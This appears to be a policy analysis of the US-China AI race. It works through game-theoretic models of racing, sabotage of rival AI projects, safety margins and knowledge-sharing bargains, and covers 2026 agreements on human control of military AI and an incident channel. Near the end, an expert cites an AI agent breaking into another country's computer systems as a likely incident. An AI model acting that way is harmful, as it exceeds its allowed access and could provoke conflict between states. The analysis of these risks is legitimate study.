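Two proposals from RAND would make AI projects harder to sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI work. The United States would also watch foreign projects closely, keep its own AI competitive, and hide, disperse and protect its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making AI industries more resilient, and draws on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

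Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Under MAD neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires a first strike on an AI project to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race between hidden, heavily protected projects would cause panic, because neither side could see what the other was doing or stop it.

Protection will calm a follower that fears an attack on its own data centres. But if the follower fears what the leader will do with a finished superintelligence, the leader's fortifications will take away its last chance to prevent this, so it has a reason to attack before they are complete. Mazarr replies that followers should become resilient too, so that even a superintelligent rival could not subdue them without suffering retaliation. This works if progress is as gradual and uneven as he expects. If one state could gain a decisive advantage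 within months, other countries would have little time to prepare.

### Whether the fear of catastrophe restrains a race

The leader might also hold back because a dangerous AI could destroy it along with everyone else. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that this fear will not slow the race. Tan uses a real-options model, in which an investment can be worth postponing because the investor can learn more by waiting. In this case, two states decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy is the leader.

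Let V be the value of the AI, I the cost of deploying it and π the probability that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each state suffers damage D. The follower gets a share S of the benefits. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect that choice. A state prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". The next table assumes a deployment cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety and no share of V for the follower. The last column counts the damage to both states.

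| Damage to each state (D) | A state prefers to lead if V exceeds | Worthwhile for the leader if V exceeds | Worthwhile for both together if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

If D is 100 and V is 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20, so each wants to deploy first even though both would be better off if neither deployed. An article from the Lowy Institute applies this reasoning to Washington and Beijing, which it describes as more afraid of losing the race than of an unsafe AI. In a nuclear stand-off, a state that holds back avoids the catastrophe, so D still affects its decision.

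The result depends on what happens when a state waits. Tan compares the leader and the follower at the moment of deployment, which means that a state's restraint neither delays the first deployment nor makes it safer. Yet in the same model, safety improves with research time τ, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. Suppose one state's restraint delays the first deployment until π has risen from 80% to 90%, which takes 43% more research time. Even if the rival then wins everything, the state that waited expects to lose only 10 instead of 20 when D is 100. It should therefore deploy first only if V exceeds

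[I + (0.9 − 0.8)D]/0.8,

which is 25 when D is 100 and 137.5 when D is 1,000. The size of the catastrophe matters again, in proportion to how much waiting reduces the risk. It drops out only if the rival would deploy at once anyway.

Tan shows that a state which trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first. If it rates its own AI as 80% safe and the rival's as 70%, and D is 100, it will deploy for any prize, however small. A warning accident could then speed up the race by making the catastrophe look worse. A state that thought its rival was safer would have a reason to wait.

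Whether fear restrains a race may therefore depend on when governments take it seriously. Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of an unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan assumes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. Evidence that one country slowed down because the other did would count against that assumption.

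Tan's model does not include sabotage, but it is easy to add. Suppose the follower has a 50% chance of stopping the leader's deployment, and ignore the small cost of the attack. Each state then prefers to lead only if V exceeds 25, rather than 12.5, because the follower stops half of the leader's attempts. Sabotage works here because it affects only the state that tries to deploy.

The size of the catastrophe, D, affects the follower's decision to sabotage even though it does not affect the leader's decision. An attack with a 50% chance of success spares the follower an expected loss of 10 when D is 100, and of 100 when D is 1,000. A greater danger can therefore make the threat of sabotage more believable even if it does not make the leader more careful. This assumes that the follower will not then deploy an equally unsafe AI of its own.

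Tan proposes two other remedies, the first of which is to share the prize. With D at 100, guaranteeing the follower 40% of the benefits would raise the value at which a state rushes to deploy from 12.5 to 62.5, the level that is best for both states together. It would also give the follower less reason to attack. But the winner would have to keep its promise after becoming dominant, so the commitment problem returns. The second remedy avoids this problem by requiring each state to deposit money before it deploys and to forfeit the deposit if it has skipped an independent safety check. The deposit would have to be twice D to reach the same level, and Tan accepts that no company or state could afford that if D is the cost of a global catastrophe.

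## Whether a large AI lead still buys time for safety

The usual argument for why a large lead in AI is safer than a close race is that a developer far ahead of its rivals can stop to test a new system and still finish first. The leader's safety margin is the time it can spend on caution before the nearest follower catches up. In the simplest version of the argument, this margin equals the lead, so a project twelve months ahead has twelve months for caution. The argument assumes that the leader would use the time for safety and that rivals can speed up their own work but cannot slow the leader's.

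### What a lead is worth when rivals cannot attack

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turns this argument into a model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

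A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, and its level of safety is

safety = lead ÷ e,

up to a maximum of 1, where the lead is the gap in capability between the top two teams. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it doesn't compete. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by undercutting it. With a lead of 0.6, the leader could be completely safe.

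The formulas Armstrong and his co-authors derive give the following chances of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and, generally, more information make a disaster more likely. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind takes fewer safety precautions, whereas teams that know nothing about any team's capability, even their own, all choose the same moderate level of caution. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

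The teams in this model cannot attack each other. Suppose they could, and sabotage took 0.4 from the leader's capability before the teams chose their safety levels. With enmity at 0.8, a lead of 0.6 would shrink to 0.2, and the leader's safety would fall from 75% to 25%. A lead of 1.2 would shrink to 0.8, which still allows complete safety. The leader can therefore be completely safe after an attack only if its original lead is at least the sum of the enmity and the damage.

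### When the follower is the danger

A careful leader may still face a reckless follower. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that are learning about a technology. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in each period. A state can deploy the technology at once or wait until it understands it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the third level, a state can deploy without any risk.

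Suppose a follower is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a 40% chance of losing without a disaster. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of e, its expected loss is e if it waits and 0.2 + 0.4e if it deploys, so it deploys if e is above one third. If its technology is so poor that its chance of winning is only 10%, with the same chance of disaster, it deploys only if e is above two thirds.

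Stafford and his co-authors find that a gap is safer than a tie when enmity is moderate or the follower's technology is weak, because the follower then deploys only if it catches up. When enmity is high and the follower's technology is fairly good, a tie is safer. A follower that has caught up can deploy something equally powerful with a better understanding of it, so it has less need to gamble. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before a reckless follower causes a disaster, so it can lose the safety margin its lead provided even if nobody attacks.

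Time spent on safety research may also achieve less than it seems. In one of their examples, where enmity is 0.3, the follower holds back if deploying its most powerful version carries a risk of between about 17% and 20%. If research brings the risk just below 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall danger rises. Further safety improvements then reduce the overall danger.

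Neither state in this model can slow the other's research. Stafford and colleagues ask whether third countries should help one side or hinder its rival to change the size of the gap, but they warn against treating the model as general advice to intervene, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. A tie in the model is safer because the follower has learned more. Espionage could have this effect, but sabotage that sets the leader back to the follower's level would leave two states that both understand the technology poorly.

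### Twelve months ahead, with one attack

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A leader is 12 months ahead and wants to spend 6 of those months on caution. A rival makes one attack, which has a 50% chance of setting the leader back 8 months.

Half the time the leader still has a lead of 12 months, and half the time it has 4, which is too little. The average of 8 months looks like enough, but the leader never ends up with that lead. The next table repeats the calculation for other leads.

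| Lead before the attack | Average lead left | Lead left if the attack succeeds | Chance of having 6 months for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | None, the follower is 2 months ahead | 50% |
| 9 months | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 months | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 14 months | 10 | 6 | 100% |
| 24 months | 20 | 16 | 100% |

Doubling the lead from 6 months to 12 does not change the leader's chance of having the full 6 months for testing, though a successful attack would leave it 4 months instead of none. With a lead of at least 14 months, the 6 it wants plus the 8 lost to an attack, the leader would keep its full 6 months even if a single attack succeeded. With two such attacks, it would need a lead of 22 months to guarantee the full 6, and a lead of 12 would give it only a 25% chance.

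### Which safety work an attack interrupts

Sabotage delays the leader but does not bring the follower's arrival forward. Suppose the leader would have finished in month 12 and the follower in month 24. If a successful attack delays the leader to month 20, the follower still finishes in month 24. The 12 months between the leader's original date and the follower's arrival remain, but for the first 8 the leader has no finished system to examine.

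How much this matters depends on how much of the safety work requires the finished system. Researchers can develop tests on earlier models, and governments can write rules and train inspectors, so all 12 months remain available for that work. Checking how the finished system behaves can't start until the system exists, so the delay takes 8 of the 12 months from it. If the leader's 6 months of caution consist of 3 months of each kind, it can do the first part during the delay and the second in the 4 months that remain. If 5 of the 6 months require the finished system, the leader is a month short.

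Theft is worse in this respect. If a spy saves the follower 8 months, the leader's lead also falls to 4, but this time all the safety work loses 8 months:

| Event | Leader finishes | Follower finishes | Time to test the finished system | Time for other safety work after month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Sabotage costs the leader 8 months | Month 20 | Month 24 | 4 months | 12 months |
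| Theft saves the follower 8 months | Month 12 | Month 16 | 4 months | 4 months |

The case above is favourable to sabotage, which may also set back safety work. An attack that destroys computers may stop the experiments that safety researchers run on them, and the leader may move those researchers to repairs. If the attacker has tampered with the model, earlier test results may be worthless. A leader that has just lost 8 months may also be unwilling to use the delay to be more cautious.

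### Protecting, hurrying and hiding

A leader that expects an attack can protect its project, hurry, hide its lead or bargain with its rivals. The next table adds each response to the illustration. The percentages show how each response changes the margin, but they can't be used to rank the four because the assumptions in the first column are invented.

| Response and its assumed effect | Lead if no attack succeeds | Lead if an attack succeeds | Time needed for caution | Chance of enough time |
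|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| Protect: takes 3 months and halves the attack's chance of success | 9 | 1 | 6 | 75% |
| Hurry: postpones 4 months of safety work until the system is finished | 16 | 8 | 10 | 50% |
| Hide: takes 2 months, and the rival attacks only 60% of the time | 10 | 2 | 6 | 70% |
| Bargain: gives away knowledge worth 4 months, and the rival keeps its promise not to attack 80% of the time | 8 | 0 | 6 | 90% |

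Protection lowers the average lead from 8 months to 7 but makes it more likely that the leader has enough time. As in the earlier models of production and defence, protection sets the leader back whether or not anyone attacks. If it delays the leader by more than 6 months here, too little time is left even if the protection works perfectly.

The leader can lengthen its lead by hurrying, but the extra months come out of its own safety work, so it gains nothing unless it finishes before its rivals can strike. If an earlier finish halved the chance of a successful attack, the leader would have enough time in 75% of cases, assuming it could do the postponed work later. But a flaw in the basic design may be much harder to correct once the system is complete, and a rival that sees the leader speed up may attack sooner.

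Concealment fits the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that teams take fewer risks when they know less about one another. But in their safest case, teams don't know their own capability either, while a leader that hides its progress still knows its own. If everyone hides their progress, the leader cannot tell how far ahead it is. It may spend 6 months on tests when the follower is only 3 months behind, or rush them when it has a year's lead. Secrecy also keeps out independent experts who could check whether the leader is using the time well.

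### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Bargaining is the only one of the four that could remove the follower's deadline altogether. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when a leader and a follower would both keep such a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

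In the model, two states do research that brings ordinary benefits and may one day produce "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, they go back to racing.

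The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first. The follower gets useful technology without paying for it, and fewer accidents happen because the leader has already tested what it shares. Stafford and Trager don't include safety spending in the model, but they expect the bargain to reduce the pressure to skimp on safety.

A very large lead can make the bargain impossible. In one example, a follower that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. When it is two behind, both sides cooperate. When it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race than share because the follower no longer threatens it enough. Stafford and Trager call this pattern the "Goldilocks effect". It occurs when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the follower would keep racing no matter how far behind it fell. If they are worth less, a follower that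 is far enough behind stops doing research, with or without a bargain.

Paying the follower to stay out of the race may fail where sharing knowledge works. If the leader only pays, the gap can grow until it no longer needs to. The follower expects this and will start racing before it happens, so the leader has no reason to begin paying. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

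The bargain can still work with some secrecy. If the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing research, the follower may still prefer not to do any, such as when the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents would be very harmful. If the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand one over at fixed intervals.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could develop them. Researchers dispute how much of this is due to the bargain. Some studies find that states receiving civilian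 help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme.

This model also leaves out sabotage, but including it could widen the range of leads at which a bargain is possible. A follower too far behind to win the race loses its leverage over the leader unless it can still wreck the leader's project. If it can, the leader has a reason to share even with a large lead. However, the follower would have to promise not to use sabotage, and this promise is hard to check because sabotage can look like an ordinary fault.

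### When slowing the leader makes the world safer

All this assumes that the leader would use its lead to be cautious. If it would deploy its system on the day it finished, the 12-month lead does nothing for safety, and sabotage that delays deployment from month 12 to month 20 gives everyone else 8 more months to prepare. Barnett and Scher count slower development among the main advantages of a world in which states threaten each other's projects. They also list as an open question how a national project racing for superintelligence would recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous. A project that could not recognise this would gain little safety from its lead.

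Delay may improve safety even if the leader is careful. In the illustration, a careful leader finishes in month 12 without an attack, tests for 6 months and deploys in month 18. After a successful attack, it finishes in month 20, tests for 4 months and deploys in month 24, just ahead of the follower. The attack removes 2 months of testing but adds 6 months for all other safety research. It therefore makes deployment more dangerous only if a month of testing improves safety more than three times as much as a month of other research.

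This calculation leaves out the main drawbacks of sabotage, including the risk of war, which Barnett and Scher rate as high. It also assumes that the leader stays careful with a rival 4 months behind, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the leader take more risks. And an attack that delayed the leader by more than 12 months would put the follower in front. If the follower is the more reckless of the two, it would then cause the disaster instead of the leader.

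Advocates of a large lead and advocates of slowing the leader therefore disagree mostly about how the leader would behave. A developer could provide some evidence of this by committing in advance to a testing period and letting outsiders confirm that it kept the commitment when a rival was catching up.

### How large the American lead is

American officials describe their country's lead over China in confident but vague terms. President Trump said in November 2026 that the United States was leading in AI "by a lot" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent was defending limits on chip exports, and his claim was about hardware rather than how good Chinese models are.

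Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is more cautious in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says the United States has an advantage, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief matters in itself because a follower that hopes to win has more reason both to race and to sabotage.

None of these statements gives the lead in months. Wildeford and Delaney's estimate of about six months covers 2022 to 2025, so it may be out of date. A lead of years in chips need not mean a lead of years in models, because Chinese developers can buy some American chips under licence, have rented computing power abroad and can learn from American models. The best measure of the safety margin would be the time the follower takes to match a given level of ability after the leading project reaches it. Comparing published models gives only a rough estimate, because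 either side may be withholding a better one.

If the lead is still about six months, a leader that wanted six months for caution would need all of it. An attack that delayed the leader by eight months would leave it two months behind.

### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except for the name. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls them an AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks are only about systems far beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry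 said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for serious incidents. After the meeting he announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said more generally that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

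These commitments do not limit how fast either country develops AI, and they do not forbid sabotage. Sharing testing methods could still help, because a leader that tests more efficiently needs a smaller margin. But Washington is not offering the kind of bargain Stafford and Trager describe. Trump does not want to share the American lead, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition.

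A prompt explanation through the incident channel might stop a country from mistaking an accident for sabotage and retaliating. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into the other country's computer systems would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. Explaining an accident may reveal how advanced the system was, so a developer hiding its lead has a reason to stay silent.
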